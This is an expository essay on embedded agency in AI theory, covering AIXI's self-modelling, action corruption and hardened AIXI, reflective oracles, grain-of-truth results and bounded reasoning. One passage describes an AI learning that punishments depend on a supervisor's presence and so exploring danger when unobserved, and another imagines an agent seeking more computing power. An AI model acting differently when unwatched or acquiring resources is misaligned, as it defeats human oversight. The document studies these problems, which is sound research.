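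Soares granted, in reply to a reader, that an agent with a heat sensor might do well at the game. He doubted that AIXItl would, since it has no way to compute less for a few steps. His main point was that Legg and Hutter's scale of intelligence doesn't measure this ability. Wyeth's criticism doesn't refute that point, but it does show that the game is a bad guide to what AIXI would fail to learn.

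Wyeth suggests a harder version in which the heat makes the hardware carry out decisions that the agent did not make. AIXI would not learn to expect this, because it plans its own decisions instead of predicting them. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, in which a robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site and the radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, making it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

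### Souls and pain

In conversations with Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He argues that people believed for most of history that they had an immaterial soul, and they mostly got along fine. If so, a false theory of its own mind does an agent little harm as long as it can predict what will happen to its body.

Critics reply that these people also had pain to protect them. Someone who believes in an immortal soul will still pull a hand away from a hot stove because it hurts. People who cannot feel pain do things not far from dropping an anvil on their heads. Some have poked themselves in the eye to see how others would react, or died jumping off a roof to impress their friends. Others walk on an injured foot until it becomes infected and a surgeon has to amputate it.

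This evidence weakens Hutter's argument, since it suggests that pain is much of what keeps people from getting hurt. But it does not show that AIXI's trouble comes from being unable to represent itself as a physical thing. People who feel no pain are as able as anyone else to think of themselves as physical, and they still get hurt. They lack something closer to a reward signal, which AIXI has. Engineers could fit a robot with sensors that lower its reward whenever something strains or burns its body. AIXI would not need to be told what its body is. It could receive these signals long before it understood their cause, and learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved.

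In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia proposes something similar, with a human supervisor who presses a punishment button as the robot approaches a cliff. Rob B has three objections. AIXI would learn what the supervisor considers dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. It might infer that there could be a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and that checking is worth a few small punishments. It would also learn that the punishments depend on the supervisor's hands being near the button, so it would have reason to find out what happens at the cliff when nobody is there.

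Sensors in the robot's body would deal with the third objection, since they go wherever the robot goes, but they would only partly deal with the others. Xia would answer the second by making the punishments rise steeply enough to outweigh any reward the robot might expect, but Rob B worries that fear of punishment could then dominate everything else the robot does. The first objection also applies to sensors, because they respond only to the dangers their designers foresaw. For example, radiation causes no pain when it flips a bit, so the robot has to find out about it from the mistakes that follow.

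### Whose mistakes were they?

Wyeth calls this kind of interference "action corruption", meaning that the agent chooses one action and something in the world turns it into another. He represents it by a function $f$, which gives the probability that the agent performs each possible action, given the action it chose and what has happened so far.

Hutter's theory never had to distinguish the action AIXI chooses from the action it performs. AIXI is the best policy given its beliefs, which determines what it does after any history it could have produced itself, but not after a history containing actions it would not have chosen.

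The usual answer is that AIXI takes the performed actions as given and plans as well as it can from there. It treats them as its own choices and learns nothing from the fact that they were bad. Programs gain or lose weight only according to how well they predict percepts, however strange the actions were. Wyeth compares this AIXI to someone who is handed the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly, and who doesn't take the friend's blunders as evidence about the rules.

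Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the actions the agent actually performed. At every step, it starts from the beginning and works out what AIXI would have chosen first. It uses that choice and the first percept to work out the second choice, and continues this way up to the present. It then plans as if it had taken all these actions. This requires a fixed rule for breaking ties, so that the same percepts always lead to the same choices. Wyeth originally called this the "off-policy" version of AIXI, because it concerns histories that depart from AIXI's own policy. He now calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation.

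Soares had already mentioned the basic step in a footnote. His simplified account of Hutter's framework defines an agent as a function of its observations alone, and he explains that the agent needs no record of its past actions because it can recompute them. Soares did this only to keep the exposition short, but once something can change the agent's actions, an agent defined this way behaves like hardened AIXI.

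To see the difference, suppose the robot can work in a radioactive room or a safe one. In the radioactive room, the right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong action earns −1, but radiation reverses the robot's choice 30% of the time. In the safe room, the reward is always 0.6. The robot has spent 100 steps in the radioactive room, choosing the right action each time, and radiation has reversed 30 of those choices.

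| | Usual AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the history it uses | 70 right, 30 wrong | 100 right |
| Rewards after the right action | 1 every time | 1 on 70 steps, −1 on 30 |
| Rewards after the wrong action | −1 every time | None recorded |
| Expected reward for choosing the right action | 1 | 0.4 |
| Room it prefers | Radioactive | Safe |

The usual AIXI correctly concludes that the right action always gives a reward of 1, but wrongly concludes that it will take the right action from now on. It therefore stays in the radioactive room and receives an average reward of 0.4 per step. Over a thousand steps, it collects about 400 instead of the 600 it would have received in the safe room. More experience will not help, because everything it observes fits its model perfectly.

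Hardened AIXI finds that choosing the right action has earned a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.4, so it moves to the safe room. In general, if radiation reverses a fraction $p$ of its choices, it expects an average reward of $1 - 2p$ in the radioactive room, and it leaves once it has learned that $p$ is above 0.2.

Some defenders of AIXI say that none of this is necessary. If the history records the commands AIXI issued rather than the movements the robot made, they argue, standard AIXI will learn the reversals as another regularity in the environment. This is right when the damage occurs between the processor and the motors. But when radiation strikes the processor itself, the history may contain the wrong command, and the robot can recover its true choice only by recalculating it.

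### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI handles corrupted actions as well as AIXI would if the corruption were one of the rules of its world. For any world, we can build a second world that applies the corruption to each action it receives and then responds as the first would. Hardened AIXI, with its actions corrupted in the first world, receives every possible sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in the second. Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two also have the same expected reward.

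In symbols, let $\mu(e \mid b)$ be the probability that the first world returns the percepts $e$ when the agent performs the actions $b$. Let $f(b \mid a, e)$ be the probability, multiplied up step by step, that the agent performs $b$ when it chose $a$. The second world is then

$$\mu_f(e \mid a) = \sum_b \mu(e \mid b)\, f(b \mid a, e)$$

If the robot chooses the right action for a single step in the radioactive room, it has a 0.7 probability of performing that action and a 0.3 probability of performing the other one. Only the right action gives a reward of 1, and it always does, so the probability of that reward is 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7.

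The proof relies on the fact that hardened AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so each sequence of percepts fixes a single list of chosen actions. The probability of those percepts is a sum over every list of actions the robot might have performed. Each term is the probability that corruption turned the chosen list into the performed one, multiplied by the probability that the world would produce those percepts in response. This is the sum in the formula above, with the chosen list as $a$. An uncorrupted AIXI in the second world would have chosen the same list after the same percepts, so it has the same probability of receiving them. The argument fails for the usual AIXI because its choices also depend on the actions it performed, so the percepts do not fix a single list.

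The theorem covers any corruption that a program could describe, even when the robot never sees what its body did. If the robot can see its body, through a camera or in a mirror, its percepts also include what the body did, so it can notice directly that its arm went left when it had chosen right.

Wyeth takes the theorem to mean that hardened AIXI deals with corruption optimally. But like AIXI itself, hardened AIXI is optimal only relative to its prior. With a dogmatic prior that assigns a high enough probability to zero reward forever in the safe room, it would stay in the radioactive one.

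The theorem also assumes that corruption occurs only after AIXI has chosen an action, and that AIXI's calculations and its memory of past percepts are always intact. A flipped bit in that memory could make the robot reconstruct choices it never made. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), go further and study agents modelled on AIXI whose code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. In later work, they treat the agent as only a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach probably captures every problem of being embedded, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

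### From scrambled commands to anvils

A robot can't learn about anvils by having them dropped on it, because the first could destroy it. Wyeth argues informally that milder interference would be enough. Before giving the robot powerful limbs, engineers would let it learn about the outside world, and would also tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting harm. The world and the effects of tampering obey the same laws of physics, so a program that uses one set of laws for both will be short and will gain weight. Such a program predicts that crushing the processor would corrupt every later action, perhaps with zero reward forever, so hardened AIXI would leave the anvil alone.

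The tampering matters because every program has to specify where AIXI's choices enter the physical world. They might enter at the processor in one program and at the motors in another. The two programs make the same predictions while the processor works perfectly. But in the second program, crushing the processor does no harm as long as the motors still run, so a robot that relied on that program might drop the anvil. Once an engineer's magnet on the processor changes what the arm does, the second program needs extra rules to explain why.

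In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia makes a similar proposal that involves a long series of barely safe hardware changes. Rob B objects that AIXI would learn what its hardware does but still assume that its future actions will come from correct reasoning about an intact memory. Hardened AIXI partly answers his objection. It still cannot believe that its choices depend on its processor, but it can believe that damage to the processor will override them, which should work just as well for avoiding anvils.

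Wyeth expects hardened AIXI to treat its choices as affecting what the robot does, rather than decide that physics settles everything. When the hardware is working, AIXI's choices are very hard to predict from physics, especially since no program in its collection can compute AIXI. Programs in which the choices determine the robot's movements predict better at those times, so they gain weight.

### Upgrades and other robots

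Hardened AIXI learns about damage by comparing what it would have chosen with what happened. It is less clear that it could learn about improvements in the same way. A real robot would run an approximation to AIXI, which makes better choices with more computing power. After an upgrade, it might recompute its past, find that many of its old actions were poor, and put them down to corruption. It could then conclude that computing power reduces corruption and seek more of it. Wyeth has been unable to prove this, because an approximation's choices may not settle down smoothly as its computing power grows. It may also be harder to foresee an upgrade than an injury, since a robot that could work out what a much smarter version of itself would do would already be as smart. (AIXI itself has unlimited computation and nothing to gain from an upgrade.)

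Hardened AIXI may also be unable to learn about its own hardware unless someone tampers with it. Rob B says that he can learn about himself by watching other people die, take drugs or suffer brain damage, because he regards himself as one mind among many. AIXI has no such category to put itself in. Wyeth suspects that hardened AIXI might not come to see itself as part of the universe just by observing computers, but he is unsure whether this is true and can't think of a case where it would cause trouble in practice.

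The radioactive room might be such a case. A robot that has seen an identical robot go in and start to misbehave should learn to stay out without going in itself. Hardened AIXI might manage this, because a program in which radiation affects all robots alike could be shorter than one that makes an exception for the robot with AIXI's camera. But without any tampering, Hardened AIXI has little evidence about whether its choices enter the physical world at the processor, where radiation would disturb them, or at the motors. Self-reflective AIXI, a later design that does predict its own actions, can learn about most kinds of corruption without the recomputation.

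Hardened AIXI also seems unable to reason from the fact that it exists, for example to conclude that it probably lives in a world where agents like it are common. Soares hoped that a proper theory of learning from inside the world would explain how much weight such reasoning deserves. Wyeth does not know whether being unable to reason this way would ever make hardened AIXI act badly.

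## Agents that must predict themselves and each other

A robot that works beside another robot has to predict what the other will do. Suppose both run AIXI. Each robot gives some weight to every computable partner, but AIXI is not computable, so neither gives any weight to the possibility that its partner runs AIXI.

This removes AIXI's main guarantee. A 1962 theorem shows that a Bayesian learner's predictions almost surely converge to the truth if its prior gives the true process some positive weight. The process can keep changing, so it may include other agents that are still learning. If the prior gives the true process no weight, the theorem does not apply. The robots might still come to predict each other well, but the theory does not guarantee it.

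The game theorists Kalai and Lehrer studied this condition in 1993, requiring each player to give at least a small probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the other players actually use. If players meet the condition in an endlessly repeated game and play their best responses to their beliefs, they end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

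Small sets are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of strategies that cooperate until step $t$ or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. A player who expects its opponent to start defecting at step 50 does best to start at step 49, and that strategy is also in the set. But this solves the problem only for one known game and a very narrow kind of opponent.

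Expanding the agents' sets of hypotheses creates a circular problem, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes for two agents. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's hypotheses, we can add it. That changes the second agent's beliefs, so its best policy may become one missing from the first agent's hypotheses. Adding that policy changes the first agent's best policy, and so on. Including every possible strategy doesn't solve the problem, because there are uncountably many and no useful prior covers them all. For two decades, theorists mostly proved that versions of the problem had no solution.

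### Predicting actions as well as percepts

AIXI predicts its percepts but not its actions. An obvious fix is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole history, so that the agent predicts both. Wyeth recalls convincing himself as a student that this solved the problem. He and Hutter later analysed the resulting agent, joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI learns from its own behaviour. A program that predicted the agent's last action well gains weight, so its predictions about the next percept count for more. An action is therefore evidence about what kind of world the agent is in, as well as a cause of what happens next.

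Joint AIXI is not computable either, so its hypotheses don't include the process that produces its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter could find no useful guarantee about those actions, so they let an adversary choose them. They considered a very simple environment in which each percept copies the last action, a pattern a person would notice almost at once. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, and the probability it gives to the whole run of percepts falls towards zero.

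Ordinary AIXI does not have this difficulty. The copying environment is one of its hypotheses, with starting weight $w$, and this hypothesis predicts every percept correctly. The probability AIXI assigns to the percepts therefore never falls below $w$, whatever actions it takes.

Normalising the prior fixes joint AIXI in this case. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, as we saw with the anvil, and normalising scales them up to total one. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, with this change, joint AIXI learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

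We can infer from this that, without normalisation, joint AIXI learns the copying rule but keeps assigning substantial probability to there being no next percept. Suppose that at some step the unnormalised agent gives 0.7 to the correct percept, 0.001 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.299 to the history ending. Normalising raises the correct percept's probability to about 0.999. It could not have helped this much if the wrong percept had a substantial share.

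The repair probably does not extend to environments that involve chance, though this is an open problem. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that confuse it. Those action sequences are incomputable and chosen by an adversary to confuse the agent, whereas joint AIXI chooses its actions for reward, so the result removes a guarantee without showing that the agent would fail in practice. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a hybrid whose hypotheses predict actions too, but are weighted only by how well they predict percepts. It gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI gives it, so it can learn whatever AIXI can.

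### Matching pennies

All these difficulties arise because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano put the agent and its hypotheses on the same level by giving every program access to the same device, a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle to check whether a given program, which may also use the oracle, outputs a given symbol with probability greater than $p$. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If it is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

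The random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output heads than tails, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs heads with probability $1-q$. When $q$ is below 1/2, heads is more likely, so the oracle should always answer yes, which would make $q$ equal to 1. When $q$ is above 1/2, the oracle should always answer no, which would make $q$ equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be 1/2.

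Two agents who predict each other can be in the same position. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. Let $h$ be the probability that the mismatcher shows heads, and suppose both players predict each other correctly. If $h$ is above 1/2, the matcher always shows heads. The mismatcher foresees this and always shows tails, so $h$ is 0, which is a contradiction. If $h$ is below 1/2, the same reasoning gives $h = 1$, another contradiction. So $h$ must be 1/2, and by a similar argument the matcher must also show heads half the time.

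At 50/50, however, both players are indifferent. Nothing about the expected rewards makes the matcher show heads exactly half the time, yet it must do so for the mismatcher's prediction to be correct. The oracle supplies the missing randomness. If heads is worth $V_H$ to an agent and tails $V_T$, both between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs heads with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(V_H - V_T + 1\right)$$

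and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. If heads is better the answer is yes, and if tails is better it is no. If they are equal, the oracle answers at random, with odds that make the agents' predictions of each other come out right. For the matcher, heads is worth $h$ and tails $1-h$, so the expression is simply $h$.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used the oracle to build reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. A machine with the oracle can compute reflective AIXI's choices, so reflective AIXI's hypotheses include a world containing a second reflective AIXI.

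In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that one of these oracles is limit-computable, so a program can approximate its answers ever more closely. This makes reflective AIXI easier to compute than exact AIXI. When two actions are equally good, a program approximating AIXI may never settle on one, whereas reflective AIXI lets the oracle choose at random.

### What the agents converge to

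The 2016 paper also proved that agents using Thompson sampling can learn to play well against each other without knowing the game, or even that other players exist. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. For any computable game and any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that the agent is playing within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. Purely Bayesian agents might never learn to play this well, because they can believe that exploring is too dangerous, like the agent that kept pressing its button.

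Kalai and Lehrer had asked about purely Bayesian players in a known, repeated game, and the 2016 paper did not prove anything complete about them. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, filled the gap. They took the set of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. Within it they constructed a strategy $\zeta$ that can stand for a player's beliefs about an unknown opponent. For every strategy $\pi$ in the set there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every history,

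$$\zeta(\text{history}) \ge c\,\pi(\text{history})$$

This gives every strategy in the set its grain of truth. The set also contains the best response to an opponent modelled as $\zeta$, so when both players respond this way, each gives positive prior probability to the strategy the other is using. By Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, the players' behaviour then almost surely comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising, because a Bayesian player always has a best response that involves no randomness.

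The earlier impossibility theorems are still correct, but this set does not meet their conditions. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomised strategy in the set, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives at least a certain probability. With a reflective oracle, we can write a strategy that violates this assumption. It goes through a list of all programs and at step $t$ does the opposite of program $t$. Every deterministic strategy in the set is program $t$ for some $t$, and at step $t$ it takes an action to which the new strategy gives zero probability.

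Foster and Young's theorem is harder to dismiss. If a tiny random real number is added to each payoff in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players do not randomise. A player who doesn't randomise can be exploited by anyone who predicts it correctly, so the players cannot act rationally and also learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their theory does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is mathematically sound, but it means that convergence depends on ties that the oracle creates by fine-tuning the players' beliefs, and real agents have no such oracle.

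The players must also share one oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues call a critical assumption and find hard to justify for people. For example, when two drivers meet on a narrow road, it is consistent for both to keep left or for both to keep right, so one reflective oracle might settle on left and another on right. Two drivers who consult different oracles could each be perfectly rational by their own predictions and still crash. Wyeth and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might be a reasonable assumption for members of a common culture or for the subagents within one mind. In both cases, something outside the theory has already coordinated the parties.

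### Sink or swim

The same circularity appears when a single agent predicts itself. Self-AIXI, the one-step planner that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to predict its later choices from its past ones. Its planning is weak at first. Once it has learned that it usually improves on its old habits, it expects its later choices to be improved too, and looking one step ahead starts to give it the benefits of looking further. MuZero works on a related principle, training a network to predict the moves that a search would choose. Wyeth and colleagues think Self-AIXI also describes human planning, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

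This works only if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers possible. Catt and colleagues assumed this condition without giving an example where it holds. Wyeth and colleagues proved in 2025 that it holds for the oracle-computable strategies.

An agent that doesn't model the world still has this problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent, AIQI, that predicts its future reward directly from its history and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. But its future reward depends on its policy, and its policy depends on its predictions, so its hypotheses must again include something that depends on the hypotheses themselves. The solution also relies on an oracle, which lets a machine compute AIQI's policy to any precision.

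Even an agent with an accurate model of itself may have reason to distrust its later choices. In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher who writes as Diffractor, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it would much rather stay where it is than drown. Once in the water, it could choose to swim across or to sink. The best policy is to jump in and swim.

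Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI plans every step itself, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. An agent that predicts its later choices values jumping at the probability that it will swim. If it estimates that probability at 0.4, it stays. It then never finds out what it would have done in the water, so its estimate may never change.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI, but their proof relies on a technical condition they call "reasonable off-policy". Wyeth thinks the condition more or less assumes the conclusion. In this example, it amounts to the agent knowing that it will swim although it has never jumped.

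We could build the agent to assume that it will carry out its plans, but then it could not learn about damage that makes a robot misbehave, such as radiation damage that might actually make it sink. Wyeth thinks this trade-off is probably unavoidable.

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, predicts actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, but uses a reflective oracle so that its own policy is among its hypotheses. Like Self-AIXI, it looks only one step ahead. Wyeth hoped to prove that its total reward would be close to the best possible if it gave a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it would keep choosing actions this way. He has since marked the theorem as "currently broken". The proof needed the agent to value every action at nearly its full worth, but the agent can undervalue actions it does not take.

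The island example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99.9% sure that it will follow its decision rule, and that the rule selects staying. To predict what would happen if it jumped, the agent must set aside the hypothesis that it follows the rule, since on that hypothesis it would not jump. Its prediction about the water then depends entirely on the other 0.1% of its beliefs. If those beliefs make sinking likely, staying looks best, so the rule does select staying. The agent can be almost certain that it follows its rule, be right about everything it actually does, and still never cross. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but says that a special choice of oracle might repair it.

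Other agents can also exploit an agent's predictions about itself. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) imagines $n$ closed boxes and a predictor who can work out how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each one. The predictor puts a prize in a box whose probability is at most $1/n$, which always exists. With ten boxes, the agent must expect to choose an empty box at least 90% of the time, however it makes its decisions. AIXI escapes this result only because, in Hutter's framework, nothing in the environment can depend on how likely AIXI thinks it is to take an action. Hoang argues that this is hard to reconcile with being part of the world, where others can study us. I think AIXI's exemption is a weakness of the model, because an agent facing such a predictor would do better to know about it, even if all it could do was choose at random.

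### Playing against a copy

An agent's knowledge of itself can also help it predict others. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025), Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google develop a theory in which each hypothesis describes a whole "universe" that includes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs about universes using its own actions as well as its percepts. It then plans using the probability of each percept given the action it is considering.

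These beliefs can link the agent's policy to the behaviour of others. Two AI systems may have the same training, two animals may share genes, and two strangers may have found the same solution to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity, and measure it for a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

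where $w$ is the agent's prior probability. $S$ is zero if the agent treats its policy and its environment as independent, and positive if it considers the combination more likely than independence would imply.

Their main example is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent is not quite sure that its opponent is a copy, and starts with these probabilities (the numbers are mine):

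| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5, or 0.9, so cooperating has an expected reward of 1.8. If it defects, the opponent defects with probability 0.9, so defecting has an expected reward of 1.2. So the agent cooperates, as it does whenever it thinks the opponent is more than 3/4 likely to make the same choice.

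An agent with separate beliefs about itself and its opponent would give the opponent a 0.5 chance of cooperating, whether or not it cooperated itself. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting. Whatever chance it gave the opponent of cooperating, it would expect exactly 1 more from defecting, so it would always defect.

Taking similarity into account can also improve prediction. In the table, $S$ for mutual cooperation is $\log_2(0.45/0.25)$, or about 0.85 bits. A standard theorem limits an agent's total prediction error in a universe to the negative logarithm of that universe's prior probability. For mutual cooperation, the limit is about 1.15 bits with linked beliefs and 2 bits with separate ones, so the difference equals $S$. Meulemans and colleagues caution that actual errors can be far below these limits, but they prove that, averaged over universes according to the linked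 prior, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one with separate beliefs.

The universal prior produces such links automatically. A program for a world with two similar agents describes their common parts only once, so it is shorter and has more weight than a program for a world with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a prior of this kind, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

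The theory still needs a grain of truth, because these universes contain agents that reason about universes. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this setting. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the same predictor, and prove that one exists.

### How far the cooperation result goes

Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the policies are also best responses given how similar the agents really are. In repeated games, agents with a grain of truth always come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

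The difference matters for cooperation because experience corrects an agent's beliefs about the results of actions it takes, but not of actions it never takes. Two copies that always cooperate never see what follows a defection. It seems that two copies could also settle into always defecting, each believing that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. This would also be a subjective equilibrium. So the theory explains how similar agents can rationally cooperate, but it doesn't show that they will do so.

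It also depends on a disputed choice in decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent should expect to happen given that it takes that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting against a copy, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues prefer the evidential version because it allows new ways to cooperate and because it fits the large models now in use, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support reasoning about interventions. The first reason will not persuade anyone who thinks cooperating with a copy is a mistake. The second is a good reason to study evidential agents, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

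Researchers also disagree about how much the linked beliefs matter. Meulemans and colleagues classify Self-AIXI as a dualistic agent because it keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. Wyeth argues that with a shared reflective oracle the two kinds of belief differ by at most a constant factor. He says Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. I think both views are right, but about different situations. The effect of a constant factor fades over a long history, but an agent playing a single round against a copy has no history to learn from, so its choice depends entirely on its prior.

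If self-reflective AIXI read its own source code, it would become almost certain of what it was about to do. To judge any other action, it would have to ask what the world is like if it does something it almost certainly won't do. The calculation never divides by zero, because every finite history keeps some probability. But as on the islands, the answer would come from hypotheses the agent hardly believes. Wyeth lists this as an open problem, and he has not yet studied how self-reflective AIXI plays against copies of itself.

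### Can an agent with unlimited computation be embedded?

Reflective AIXI can share a world with equally powerful agents and include them in its hypotheses. If being embedded means being part of a world that one can reason about correctly, then reflective AIXI is embedded and differs from a real agent only in how much computation it has. But Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant's example of an embedded agent, is also smaller than her world and cannot hold a complete hypothesis about it. By their description, an agent with unlimited computation is not embedded.

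Wyeth takes the objection seriously. In a world with limited computation, every agent has limited computation too, so a theory of unlimited embedded agents might be what he calls a "theory of nothing". One could try to define such an agent as the limit of real agents with more and more computing power, but the result might depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than the world's.

He pursues the theory anyway, because some problems of being embedded do not seem to come from limited computation. However much computation an agent and its copies have, the world can still interfere with the agent's decisions, and its choices can still be evidence about its copies. He regards reflective oracles as a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others of similar or lower intelligence.

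I agree with Wyeth that these problems are worth separating, and the grain of truth results show that separating them can work. We now know that an ideal Bayesian agent can include a world containing its equals among its hypotheses, which once seemed impossible. But the theory only lets us evaluate agents that powerful. We can use it to explain why reflective AIXI is well designed for a world of reflective AIXIs, but not to judge whether a robot with a small processor uses that processor well.

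## Reasoners with too little computing time

A robot with a small processor can consider only a few hypotheses, and the true one is probably not among them. Its reasoning can then go badly wrong, even about something as simple as a coin.

Suppose a Bayesian agent considers just two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.2 and that it lands heads with probability 0.8. It starts with equal confidence in each, but the coin is in fact fair. Heads is four times as likely under the 0.8 hypothesis, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of that hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the odds are

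$$4^{H-T}$$

With a fair coin, $H - T$ is a random walk. It almost surely returns to zero infinitely often and passes every level in both directions, so the agent's confidence swings between the two hypotheses forever. The agent also spends very little time undecided. After 100 tosses, the chance that the two hypotheses are tied is only 8%, and a gap of ten, which means odds of a million to one, is not unusual.

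A statistics blog post, *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020), calls this Berk's paradox. The two hypotheses fit equally well, yet at any late time the agent is almost certain of one, and which one is random. The name comes from Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), which showed that a Bayesian's beliefs need not converge when the truth is not among the hypotheses.

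The agent's beliefs swing endlessly only when the hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that under suitable conditions, beliefs settle near whichever hypothesis is closest to the truth. If the coin landed heads 51% of the time, the 0.8 hypothesis would pull ahead after some thousands of tosses and stay ahead. The agent would then stop changing its mind, but it would be permanently certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time.

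In both cases, a Bayesian agent still has the guarantee that its predictions will never be much worse than those of its best hypothesis. With two equally weighted hypotheses, the agent's total loss, measured in bits, is at most one bit more than the better hypothesis's. But both hypotheses are poor, and someone who always gives heads a 50% chance does better by about a third of a bit per toss without learning anything.

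Good relative predictions also do not protect the agent from losses when it acts. Suppose that before each toss it may bet on either side, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. It bets whenever it thinks one side is more than 2/3 likely, which is always true unless it has seen equally many heads and tails. Since the coin is fair, it loses half a point per bet on average, or nearly 500 points over a thousand tosses.

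### Why the true hypothesis is missing

Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would solve the problem, and AIXI's programs already include one for a fair coin. An agent inside its world cannot fix its model of the whole world as easily, because a complete model would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, in every detail.

This doesn't quite prove that the agent can't store a true description of the world. A program can contain a description of its own code, and a short description might be enough to specify the laws of physics and the starting state of the universe. *Embedded Agency* accepts that an agent could have the right description and still be able to work out its consequences only very roughly. But then the agent can't use the description as a Bayesian would. To update the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, the agent has to know what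 the hypothesis predicted, and working that out may take more computing than the agent can do. Soares's predictor, which gave zero probability to every world that contained it, had the same difficulty.

AIXI's predictions are guaranteed to be nearly as good as those of any computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable, so this guarantee doesn't depend on realizability. *Embedded Agency* points out, however, that the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability. The losing bets on the coin show why we can't infer good actions from the guarantee about predictions. Without realizability, an agent can also be wrong about averages, hidden causes, and how far to trust its own confidence.

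### The best program for a given machine

One response is to stop asking what a perfect reasoner would believe. In 1995, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs instead of actions. They call an agent bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same surroundings:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \,\in\, \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

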